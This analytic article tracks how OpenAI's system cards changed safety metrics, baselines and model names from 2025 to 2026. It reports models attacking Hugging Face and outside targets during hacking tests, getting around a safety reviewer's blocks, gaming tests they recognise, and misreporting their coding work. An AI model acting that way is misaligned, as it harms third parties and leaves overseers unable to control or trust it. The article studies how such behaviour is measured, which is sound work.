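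The most likely explanation appeared a month later in the card for GPT-5.2. OpenAI had removed the StrongReject examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because it said the test was otherwise highly saturated. It labeled the results "StrongReject filtered" and listed 0.850 for the October 3 version and 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant, the same figures as in November, citing the November addendum for the 0.850. OpenAI therefore seems to have already filtered the test in November without saying so. Its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from the same month, also gave single StrongReject scores and described the test without mentioning a filter.

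Removing easy prompts from a test can lower a model's score a lot even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model fails 53 of 1,000 prompts and scores 0.947 (the simple average of the August 15 version's October scores). If the developer deletes 833 prompts that every model passes, the model fails 53 of the remaining 167 and scores 0.683.

Filtering does not fully explain the published figures, however. It removes only prompts that all the models pass, so within a category it should multiply every model's failure rate by the same factor and leave the ratio between two models' rates unchanged. In October the August 15 version failed between 1.5 and 1.8 times as often as the October 3 version, depending on the category. In November it failed 2.1 times as often, at 31.7% against 15.0%. Combining the four categories cannot produce a ratio above 1.8, so the rest of the gap must have another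 cause, such as random variation between runs, additional categories of prompts or a change to the graders.

OpenAI did not print any one model's score on both the full and the filtered test, so a reader cannot determine how much of the fall came from each cause. The reader can still compare models within the November table, where the fast model improved from 0.683 in August to 0.850 in October and 0.976 with GPT-5.1. A comparison across documents would hide this improvement, because GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.976 is almost the same as gpt-5-main's August score in its best category.

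An earlier shift also went unexplained. In the o3 card from April 2025, OpenAI gave o3 a single StrongReject score of 0.97, but in August it gave the same model four scores between 0.985 and 0.995. Within eight months, OpenAI used the name "StrongReject" for a single score, a score against the strongest attacks, four scores by subject and a single score on filtered prompts.

### What the October version reveals

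The October addendum introduced two tests. The mental health test checks responses to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test checks whether the model encourages an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had written in August that it was working on measures for this area. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update it released on October 3.

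In November OpenAI ran both tests on GPT-5.1 Instant and on the two dated versions of its predecessor. GPT-5.1 Instant scored better than the August 15 version in all 13 categories of the Production Benchmarks. It scored better than the October 3 version in seven categories, the same in one and worse in the five below.

| Test | August 15 | October 3 | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
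| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Sexual content | 0.782 | 0.951 | 0.917 |
| Violence | 0.829 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.862 | 0.961 | 0.957 |

OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 with both the August and October 3 versions, which gave a more complete account than most system cards do. With only the August version as a baseline, the addendum would have shown nothing but improvement, even though most users were moving from the October 3 version, which had been ChatGPT's default for more than five weeks when GPT-5.1 came out. Using only the October 3 version would have shown the decline from that version, but not how much better GPT-5.1 still was than the August one.

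OpenAI called the decline in the mental health score, from 0.944 to 0.883, slight, though the failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. On emotional reliance, the failure rate rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations in either test or say which differences were statistically significant. The mental health decline would be significant at the 5% level if that test has more than about 160 conversations, even with the two sets of results treated as independent samples.

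The November addendum also includes early evidence from A/B tests, in which different groups of users receive different models. OpenAI reported that in real conversations GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly better than the October 3 version on mental health and seemed slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the fixed test showed a slight decline from gpt-5-thinking on emotional reliance, but the A/B tests showed an improvement with high confidence.

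These results can all be correct. OpenAI explained that its fixed tests use conversations close to a worst case, usually very long ones in which earlier turns contain bad responses from past models. Undesired responses are extremely rare in ordinary use, so a small A/B test finds few of them. But OpenAI gave only the direction and confidence of the A/B results, not the rates, so readers can't weigh them against the test scores.

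The low scores for the August 15 version also call for caution. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its models at the time, including the August 15 version, were handling badly. That choice lowers the August 15 scores, so the rise from August to October probably overstates the improvement in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that the October update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80% in general, whereas the failure rate on its mental health test fell by about 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%.

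Those failure rates come from the October addendum, where the scores were 0.273 and 0.926 instead of November's 0.251 and 0.944. The emotional reliance score for the August 15 version changed much more in the 16 days between the two documents, from 0.507 to 0.688. OpenAI had warned in October that the new tests might evolve, but it did not mention a change in November.

Scores in older categories also differed between the two addenda, enough to change the conclusions about the October update. In the October addendum, the score for conversations about the intention to self-harm rose from 0.874 to 0.933 with the update. In the November addendum, both versions scored 0.893. The extremism score fell slightly with the update in the October addendum, from 0.933 to 0.925, but rose in the November addendum, from 0.922 to 0.978. One possible reason is that OpenAI tested the two versions at different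 times for the October table. It marked only the two new tests as run retrospectively on the August 15 version, so that version's other scores may date from August.

The December card also makes the declines after October 3 easier to follow. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.995 on mental health, higher than all its predecessors. On emotional reliance it scored 0.938, just below GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.945. OpenAI left the October 3 version out of that table, so readers have to go back to the November document to see that it had scored 0.986 on emotional reliance. Comparing emotional reliance scores across the two documents is fairly safe because GPT-5.1 Instant has the same score in both.

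### Retiring the Standard tests

OpenAI announced in the August card that it would replace the saturated Standard set with the Production Benchmarks. The September 15 addendum, less than six weeks later, includes only the Production Benchmarks, as do the October and November addenda.

The new tests usually use conversations of several turns, so a model may have to refuse a request that develops gradually. They are also harder than the old tests, which leaves more room for improvement. In September, OpenAI reported that o3, which had nearly perfect Standard scores, scored 0.677 on threatening hate and 0.717 on nonviolent illicit advice in the new tests.

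OpenAI gave notice of the change and published both sets once, which was better than its later handling of StrongReject. But the overlap soon became less useful because the Production Benchmarks also changed. In the September addendum, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.877 on personal data and 0.79 on nonviolent illicit advice, but in November OpenAI reported 0.966 and 0.865 for the same model. OpenAI did not explain whether it had updated the model, changed the prompts or revised the grading. It acknowledged in the GPT-5.3-Codex card in early 2026 that it was continually changing both the tests and their categories, and it later warned readers against comparing scores across cards.

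The addenda also don't measure excessive caution. OpenAI's o3 card included a not_overrefuse score with the Standard set, and o3's 0.84 left far more room for change than its scores on harmful requests. The autumn addenda include only not_unsafe for disallowed content, so readers cannot tell whether a higher score reflects better judgment or more refusals. This matters for the mental health results because a model that ended every difficult conversation might pass the test without helping anyone.

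OpenAI's announcement did not cover the "challenging" set of refusal tests, which had appeared beside the Standard set in the o3 card. The GPT-5 card has no results for the challenging set and no explanation for leaving it out. Saturation justified dropping the Standard set, but the challenging set was not saturated, as o3 had scored 0.92 on it overall and 0.82 on threatening hate.

### Baselines from the latest versions

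In the o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards, OpenAI notes that figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from launch values. It was still using this note for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026.

The policy makes practical sense. Customers choosing between an old and a new model need to know how the old one behaves now. OpenAI can also run a new test on a model that is still in service, whereas it may no longer have a working copy of the launch version. The drawback is that the older model's launch score and its later baseline may differ because the model was updated or because the test was, and the note does not separate the two.

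The difference is sometimes substantial. OpenAI reported a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 0.51 for o3 in the o3 card, but 0.46 in August, when it reported 0.40 for gpt-5-thinking. The new model's rate is 11 points below o3's launch score but only 6 points below its August score, so nearly half of the apparent gain comes from the change in o3's score. That change accounts for an even larger share of the apparent gain in accuracy. gpt-5-thinking scored 0.55, which is 6 points above o3's launch score of 0.49 but only 1 point above o3's August score of 0.54.

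The choice of baseline can make an improvement look like a decline. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Thinking a perfect 1.000 on personal data. In December, it gave the same model 0.931 on the category of the same name and gave GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.966. GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore beat its predecessor's December score but fell short of its November score. OpenAI noted with the December table that results vary somewhat from run to run, which may fully explain the discrepancy, but it did not say how much variation to expect.

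It is also unclear how often OpenAI reruns the tests. The eight StrongReject scores for gpt-5-thinking and o3 in the September addendum match those in the August card to three decimal places. In the GPT-5.2 card, all 16 scores for GPT-5.1 Instant that can be matched by name with the November addendum are identical. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, six of the 16 changed. Because model responses vary between runs, this pattern suggests that OpenAI copied many of the older scores and measured others again. If a test changed before OpenAI copied an old score, that score would not be comparable with the new model's. A measurement date beside each score would let readers check whether it was copied.

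## Changing model names from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

To compare a new model with its predecessor, a reader first has to identify the predecessor. OpenAI made this harder between March and August 2026 by skipping a number in one product line, replacing most of its old labels with the names Sol, Terra and Luna, and then using the name GPT-5.6 Sol for two different models at the same time.

### GPT-5.4 Thinking and its two predecessors

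In early 2026, OpenAI's names combined a version number with a word for the kind of model: Instant for quick answers, Thinking for long reasoning, Codex for programming and Pro for a slower, more expensive service. Not every kind of model received every version number. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.3-Codex, but the GPT-5.4 Thinking card of March 5 notes that "there is not a model named GPT-5.3 Thinking" and gives GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline.

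The note kept readers from looking for a card that never existed, but GPT-5.2 Thinking was not the only baseline. OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.3-Codex on avoiding destructive actions, such as overwriting a user's work. It also cited GPT-5.3-Codex as the precedent for treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as High capability in cybersecurity. Someone who looked only at the Thinking models would see the cybersecurity rating rise with GPT-5.4 and miss that OpenAI had already given that rating to a Codex model.

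OpenAI also replaced StrongReject, the jailbreak test it had changed several times in 2025, with a harder one in which an attacker adapts over several turns. The old series of scores ended, but OpenAI also ran GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking on the new test, so readers could still compare three generations.

### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day, but the card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. They found no public safety results for it. OpenAI had published capability scores for Pro, such as 83.3% on the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude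 Opus 4.6.

Mahajan and the co-author discovered the problem after Mahajan mixed up two model names and spent $6,000 of the co-author's computing budget running LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did much better than they expected, and they then found that it had no system card to check the result against.

Readers questioned whether Pro was a separate model. One commenter believed that it used the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as GPT-5.4 Thinking, with added software that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. If so, OpenAI had tested the model but had not published tests of it running this way. Mahajan and the co-author accepted the correction and added a prominent note that Pro models were "probably just fancy scaffolding". They also acknowledged that Pro models had lacked safety cards since at least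 o3-pro, and that others had complained before. They still wanted independent researchers to test such releases, because the complete system can do more than the model alone. OpenAI charged much more for Pro and listed it separately for developers.

OpenAI did not reply in that discussion, but it explained its general position seven weeks later in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It wrote that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computing in parallel. OpenAI treats the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or safeguards. It had separately tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology because the ordinary model was near the High threshold. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), a review of the card, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the practice fine in most cases.

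The proxy argument is stronger for refusals than for dangerous capabilities, because refusals depend largely on training that the two versions share, whereas extra computing can increase dangerous capabilities. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, so Pro's rating would have differed only if it reached Critical, the level above High, or reached High in AI self-improvement. That may well have been unlikely, but outsiders could not check without Pro's scores. The critics were right that the public had no safety results for OpenAI's most capable system, although they were wrong to present Pro as an entirely untested model.

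With GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed what "Pro" refers to. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on its developer forum, describes Pro as a mode that developers switch on, without its own model name. In August, Android Authority listed Pro as the highest setting on a ChatGPT slider that starts at Instant. These labels match OpenAI's explanation and make readers less likely to look for a separate card. They also make it easier to forget that the top setting may be more capable than the one OpenAI tested.

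### Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI introduced the names Sol, Terra and Luna in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* on June 26, 2026. The number gives the generation, and the names stand for "durable capability tiers that can advance on their own cadence". Sol was the flagship, Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna was the fastest. A million output tokens cost $30 with Sol, $15 with Terra and $6 with Luna.

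In principle, tier names make it easier to find a model's predecessor, because a reader can look for the previous model with the same tier name. The first three models had no predecessors with the same tier names, so OpenAI compared all of them with the earlier Thinking models and GPT-5.5. That comparison is natural for Sol, which took over as flagship, but less so for Luna.

The tiers became ambiguous within three months. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its most capable model, and then GPT-6 Sol as a cheaper alternative, documented in an appendix to Astra's card. GPT-5.6 Sol now had two successors, because Astra replaced it at the top of the range while GPT-6 Sol kept the Sol name. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as a baseline for both.

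### Four publications in six weeks

The first safety document for the new family was OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), also dated June 26. At the US government's request, OpenAI initially gave the models only to a small group of trusted partners. It promised an updated card for the general release.

OpenAI published that card on July 9 as a separate document, so readers can compare the two versions. The tables for health and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) are the same in both. OpenAI added to its summary that its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol now blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models.

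On August 3, OpenAI added text to the web version of the July card about GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find new attacks on other models. It dated the addition and kept the older prompt injection results above it. The PDF, still dated July 9, does not include the addition. This omission became a problem in September, when OpenAI dropped the older tests because they were saturated and described the GPT-Red tests as "introduced in the GPT‑5.6 system card". A researcher who followed that reference to a saved copy of the July PDF would not find the tests.

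The last of the four publications, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), came out on August 6. It is a separate document because it covers new versions of Sol and Luna.

### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had tuned the new version of Sol for everyday conversation. The company explained in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that this version would be available only in ChatGPT's chat service. The version in Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's services for programming and professional tasks, would not change, as The Decoder also reported. A subscriber who used "GPT-5.6 Sol" for both chat and programming was therefore using two different models. Luna also had two versions, but Terra did not.

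In the August document, OpenAI labeled the versions "July" and "August" and wrote that the new ones "do not replace" the old. The labels were clear, but OpenAI wrote little about how the two versions of Sol differ. It mostly compared the new models with GPT-5.5 Instant because they were replacing that model in ChatGPT. One exception is a table on refusing dangerous biology requests, in which August Sol scored 0.954 on the most severe requests and July Sol scored 0.943. On requests with both harmless and harmful uses, August Sol scored 0.945 and July Sol scored 0.911.

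OpenAI also relied on July results for some of its risk assessment. It did not test August Sol for AI self-improvement, because the model's capabilities were similar to July Sol's on several other evaluations. It also skipped one of three tests for Critical capability in biology. July Sol had scored 0.529 on that test, against a threshold of 0.600. August Sol was already below the threshold on the other two, which settled the result because OpenAI decides by majority. These are reasonable ways to save effort, but they make the August document incomplete without the July card.

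OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June without changing its name, and the version used for comparison can determine whether a newer model looks better or worse. In simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI reported scores of 0.839 for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, 0.967 for the June update and 0.901 for August Sol. August Sol did better than the original but worse than the June update, which it replaced. OpenAI used the June update as its baseline and reported a statistically significant decline, although it had seen no increase in bad responses in trials with real users.

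OpenAI was less careful with the health results. It reported that August Sol gained 15.6 points on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' uses of chatbots, but the table has only one column for GPT-5.5 Instant and none for the June update, so readers can't tell how much August Sol improved on the version it replaced.

### A gain of 0.3 points or 6.8

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol had scored 60.8 on HealthBench Professional, a gain of 0.3 over "GPT-5.6 Sol", without giving the month of the earlier model. The baseline of 60.5 is July Sol's score. The gain over August Sol, which scored 54.0, would be 6.8.

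OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the grading criteria. It subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

| Model | Adjusted score | Unadjusted score | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 54.0 | 56.6 | 2,894 |
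| GPT-6 Sol | 60.8 | 59.5 | 1,573 |

The July Sol and August Sol scores probably come from different reasoning settings, so the 6.5-point gap between them does not show that the update made Sol worse at medicine. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest setting available to users and its capability assessments at the highest. It did not specify which setting it used for HealthBench Professional, but it compared August Sol only with Instant models, which suggests the lowest. In the July card, it compared Sol with models that reason at length. That card plots scores against reasoning effort for many tests, but its health table gives one score per model without stating the setting.

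For the same reason, the 6.8-point gain is not good evidence of progress between generations. GPT-6 Sol may have reasoned for longer than August Sol. The reported 0.3-point gain is probably the fairer comparison, since OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol in a table with scores from the July card. But OpenAI did not state GPT-6 Sol's reasoning setting or give margins of error, so the gain could be noise. The published scores also don't show how GPT-6 Sol compares with August Sol at the setting people used when chatting with August Sol.

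The length adjustment also affects the result. Without it, GPT-6 Sol scored 4.6 points below July Sol and 2.9 above August Sol. Because its answers were about half as long as July Sol's, the adjustment turned the decline from July Sol into a slight gain. That may be fair if the shorter answers left out nothing important. However, OpenAI cautioned that on two related tests, HealthBench and HealthBench Hard, GPT-6 Sol's answers were shorter than those OpenAI had used to calibrate the adjustment.

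Even documents published on the same day can report different baseline scores. GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 on HealthBench Professional in the July 9 card but 49.5 in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026). Both give the same scores for Sol, Terra and Luna, so Sol's gain over GPT-5.5 was 8.7 points according to the card and 11.0 according to the announcement.

GPT-5.4's score on the main HealthBench test also changed between March and April, from 62.6 to 55.7 before any length adjustment. OpenAI explained in April that it had updated its implementation of the test and recalculated older scores. But the average length of GPT-5.4's answers also fell by about a third, from 3,311 characters to 2,275, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed. A new way of grading would not shorten the answers, so OpenAI had probably also used a different version of GPT-5.4 or different settings.

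### Merged and renamed tests

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed two categories in the Production Benchmarks, its difficult tests for forbidden content, and explained both changes in a note. It renamed "violence" to "gore" because the category covers graphic content rather than help with violent acts. It called this "a naming change, not a change in the underlying evaluation". It also merged "harassment" into "hate" because the two overlapped.

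The note about gore mattered because gore was the only category in which OpenAI reported that the GPT-5.6 models did worse than earlier ones. Sol scored 0.708, Terra 0.600 and Luna 0.585, against 0.800 for GPT-5.5. Without the note, a reader of the April card might have thought OpenAI had dropped the violence test and added a new one with low scores.

The hate category is harder to follow. The table compares the scores in the April card for GPT-5.5 with those in the July card for GPT-5.6.

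| Model | Harassment (April) | Hate (April) | Merged hate (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.706 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.790 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.822 | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.982 |

If OpenAI had pooled the two sets of prompts, each model's merged score should fall between its harassment and hate scores. For the three oldest models, the merged score instead equals the old hate score to three decimal places. OpenAI may have copied the old hate scores, or it may have kept the hate prompts and discarded the harassment ones.

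GPT-5.5's rise to 1.000 suggests that the test or its grading also changed. In April, OpenAI attributed the model's score of 0.868 to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow, so it may have fixed the problem before July. GPT-5.5 Instant's scores fit this explanation. In May its hate score was 0.077 below GPT-5.3 Instant's, but in August both had perfect scores. If OpenAI corrected the test without rerunning the oldest models, some or all of the apparent improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 comes from the correction.

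Harassment was the lowest-scoring category for all four models in the April table. OpenAI's reason for the merger is plausible, but the new table no longer shows whether models were improving on harassment.

### The forecast that OpenAI could not check

OpenAI still counted harassment separately when it forecast how often a new model would break its policies in real use. To do this, it takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last response, and uses an automatic grader to count violations. After release, OpenAI can check the forecast against what the model actually does, which makes a forecast more useful than an ordinary test score.

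OpenAI forecast about 47 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the apparent 85% fall from GPT-5.5 to Sol probably comes from a change in OpenAI's method between the two forecasts. When OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it predicted about the same overall rate of violations and found no significant change in harassment.

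The change also prevented OpenAI from checking its forecast for GPT-5.5. By July it had rates from the model's real use, but it wrote that these were not comparable with its April estimates, "making it infeasible to fairly validate them". It promised to prioritize such checks for future cards.

OpenAI ran a more limited check of the new method. It had GPT-5.5 rewrite responses in GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the simulated violation rates with the real ones. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior such as deception. The simulation can therefore reproduce the behavior of a model already in use, but predicting a new model's behavior is harder because users may talk to it differently. OpenAI could have tested its April forecast by applying the old method to a sample of real GPT-5.5 conversations, if it still had the old software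 and grader.

### The warning against comparing cards

In its April card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said only that older models' scores "may vary slightly" from those at launch. Starting with the preview card, it added a stronger warning that scores outside the current table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones. It repeated this warning in the GPT-6 Astra card.

The changes to the hate test and the forecasts show that the warning was justified. But the warning also implies that scores within the table are comparable, which is doubtful. The July table has eight categories. All 24 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking are identical to those in the April card, if the merged category is matched with the old hate test. For GPT-5.5, seven of the eight scores changed. As in the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI seems to have copied some older scores and remeasured others.

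OpenAI neither merged nor renamed the violent wrongdoing category, but GPT-5.5's score in it still fell from 0.979 in the April table to 0.940 in the July table. GPT-5.4 scored 0.971 in both, so GPT-5.5 looks slightly better than GPT-5.4 in April and worse in July. Sol's 0.934 is close to GPT-5.5's July score but well below its April score. Readers can't tell whether the newer models became less safe or the test became harder.

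OpenAI was still much more open about these changes than it had been in November 2025, when it seems to have removed easy prompts from StrongReject without telling readers. Its notes on hate, gore and the failed forecast check do not replace the missing measurements, but they let readers avoid false conclusions they could not otherwise have recognized.

Readers lose the most when they try to follow trends over several generations of models. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 had each committed serious unauthorized actions (level 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4) in 0.01% of simulated coding tasks. In July, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than GPT-5.5, but noted that the severity levels were "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. OpenAI had retested GPT-5.5, so readers could compare Sol with its immediate predecessor, but they could not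 measure the change since GPT-5.4.

A table that covers several generations can reveal small declines between neighboring models that add up. In the July table, the gore score fell from 0.877 for GPT-5.2 to 0.831 for GPT-5.4, 0.800 for GPT-5.5 and 0.708 for Sol. In the April card's table, however, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.846, slightly above GPT-5.4.

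## The GPT-6 Astra system card and its change log

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and edited it at the same URL on at least three dates that month. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework.

On the Safety Evaluations Hub, a new "last updated" date was the only sign of an edit. OpenAI opened the Astra card with a change log, a dated list of edits since publication. The table summarizes the log's six entries.

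| Date | Edit | Missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Explained how the alignment tests relate to training, and expanded on their limits | The original wording |
| September 9 | Renamed and revised a section on models that reason about their own tests, and removed a plot | The plot |
| September 22 | Corrected Astra's scores on the HealthBench medical tests | The old scores and the nature of the error |
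| September 22 | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | – |
| September 22 | Noted that the appendix has results from updated alignment tests | What changed in the tests |
| September 29 | Added an appendix on dots, agents that run continuously on Astra | – |

OpenAI also put dated notes beside several of the passages it edited, so a reader who goes straight to the health results can see that they changed. The publication date at the top is still September 3, so a citation with only that date could refer to any of at least four versions. A writer can identify the version by also citing the date of the latest log entry.

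### Changes to the alignment chapter

The alignment chapter describes tests of whether Astra respects restrictions and tells users the truth about its work. A model can do well on such tests because it trained on similar tasks, and then behave worse elsewhere. In the first edit of September 9, OpenAI addressed this problem by stating that it built two of the tests after Astra had finished training. It developed a third after a July incident in which OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI writes that it did not build training tasks to reproduce the incident, although it did penalize cheating in other tasks.

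The chapter now also has warnings that a model with no failures on these tests may still fail in other settings. Results in the same chapter from the UK's AI Security Institute support these warnings. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly.

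OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page dated September 3, probably preserves some of the card's original wording. It has the same seven-point summary that opens the card, except that the card's third point, on alignment, has an additional sentence. That sentence refers readers to the alignment chapter for an explanation of what the results mean, including "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness" (a model's recognition that it is being tested).

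OpenAI probably added that sentence on September 9, but the log entry for that date covers only the alignment chapter, and the summary has no dated note. Few readers would object to the edit, since it made the summary more cautious. But it suggests that the log is incomplete, and the summary is the part of the card that people are most likely to read.

The second edit of September 9 concerned metagaming, OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI now separates this from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. For example, a model might leave a trap alone because it has recognized the trap. "Oversight gaming" replaces "undermining evaluation validity", the term OpenAI used in its previous card, so anyone following the measure has to search for both names.

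OpenAI removed a plot comparing metrics, saying this was "to reduce confusion", and added examples of the models' reasoning. The plot may well have been confusing, but its removal leaves anyone who cited it in the first six days without a source. OpenAI could have moved it to the end of the card and labeled it as withdrawn.

Evaluation awareness also complicates comparisons between generations. If a new model recognizes tests more often than its predecessor, it may behave better in tests but not in real use, even when the test, grader and settings are the same. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning level. Citing this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its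 alignment.

In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether test awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, and the reduction was then about 57%. This makes that explanation less likely, but the check misses cases in which a model recognized the test without writing that down.

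### The HealthBench correction

On September 22 OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because of a "misconfiguration" in the earlier tests. It did not give the old scores or explain the misconfiguration. No PDF or saved copy of the card from before that date seems to be available. A copy of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, saved on September 5 contains one earlier score. The table gives scores adjusted for the length of the answers.

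| Test | Astra before correction | Astra after correction | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4 (announcement) | 64.7 | 60.5 |
| HealthBench | Unknown | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | Unknown | 36.6 | 33.1 |
| HealthBench Consensus | Unknown | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Even the 63.4 may differ from the card's original score, because the announcement and the card give different scores elsewhere. Astra scored 39.0% in the announcement and 31.5% in the card on an internal test of writing exploits for recently disclosed software vulnerabilities. The log shows that OpenAI revised Astra's results on the other three health tests, but not by how much or in which direction.

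If the card originally listed 63.4, the correction increased Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. That 1.3-point change would be about four times GPT-6 Sol's reported gain of 0.3 points, which is another reason to doubt that the gain reflects progress.

The log entry was still useful, since anyone who had cited the old scores could learn that those scores were wrong. With one more line giving the old and new scores, readers could also have seen which earlier conclusions needed to change.

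### Changes to the launch announcement

OpenAI had also revised scores in the announcement, which has no change log. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared copies saved by the Internet Archive with the page as it stood on September 4. The last column of the table comes from the copy saved on September 5.

| Result | September 3, 2:23 p.m. | September 3, about 5:20 p.m. | September 4 | September 5 |
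|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

All five results had returned to their first published values by September 5. On the evening of the launch, the page showed Astra with half the hallucination rate that OpenAI finally kept, and with a much larger lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics.

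OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect the performance available to users. It also said that GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.5% on the exploit test came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because developers are still adjusting the model and the test setup before a launch. Chen wanted companies to report what had changed in the assessment when they revise a score. OpenAI partly did this for the HealthBench correction, giving a reason but no details.

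A log is also of limited use when the test is poorly described. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini that the card omitted the number of items in the hallucination test. With fewer than about 475 items, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would not be statistically significant, treating the two results as independent samples. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell and rose at the same times as Astra's, which suggests that OpenAI had changed something common to both results.

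### Five alignment tests run again

OpenAI handled its revised alignment tests better. By the time it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card on September 22, it had "slightly updated" five tests. It reran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the updated versions, put the new results in the appendix and left the original results in the main text.

Three of the tests check whether a model respects limits. In the Auto-Review test, a second model has blocked a command as unsafe, and the tested model fails if it tries to get around that decision. The warnings test is similar, but the obstacle comes from the work environment, such as an "access denied" error. The honeypot test combines an extremely difficult hacking problem with an easier target that is off limits. The other two concern honesty. One measures misleading claims about coding work, and the other measures how often a model fails to mention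 that its search tool was unavailable.

All figures below are failure rates at the highest reasoning level. A dash means OpenAI gives no figure in the text. An asterisk marks figures from the dots appendix of September 29, where OpenAI did not say which version of the test it used.

| Test | Model | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 7.3% |
| Auto-Review | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |
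| Warnings | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | – |
| Warnings | GPT-6 Astra | 19% | 17.4%* |
| Honeypot | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 59.6% |
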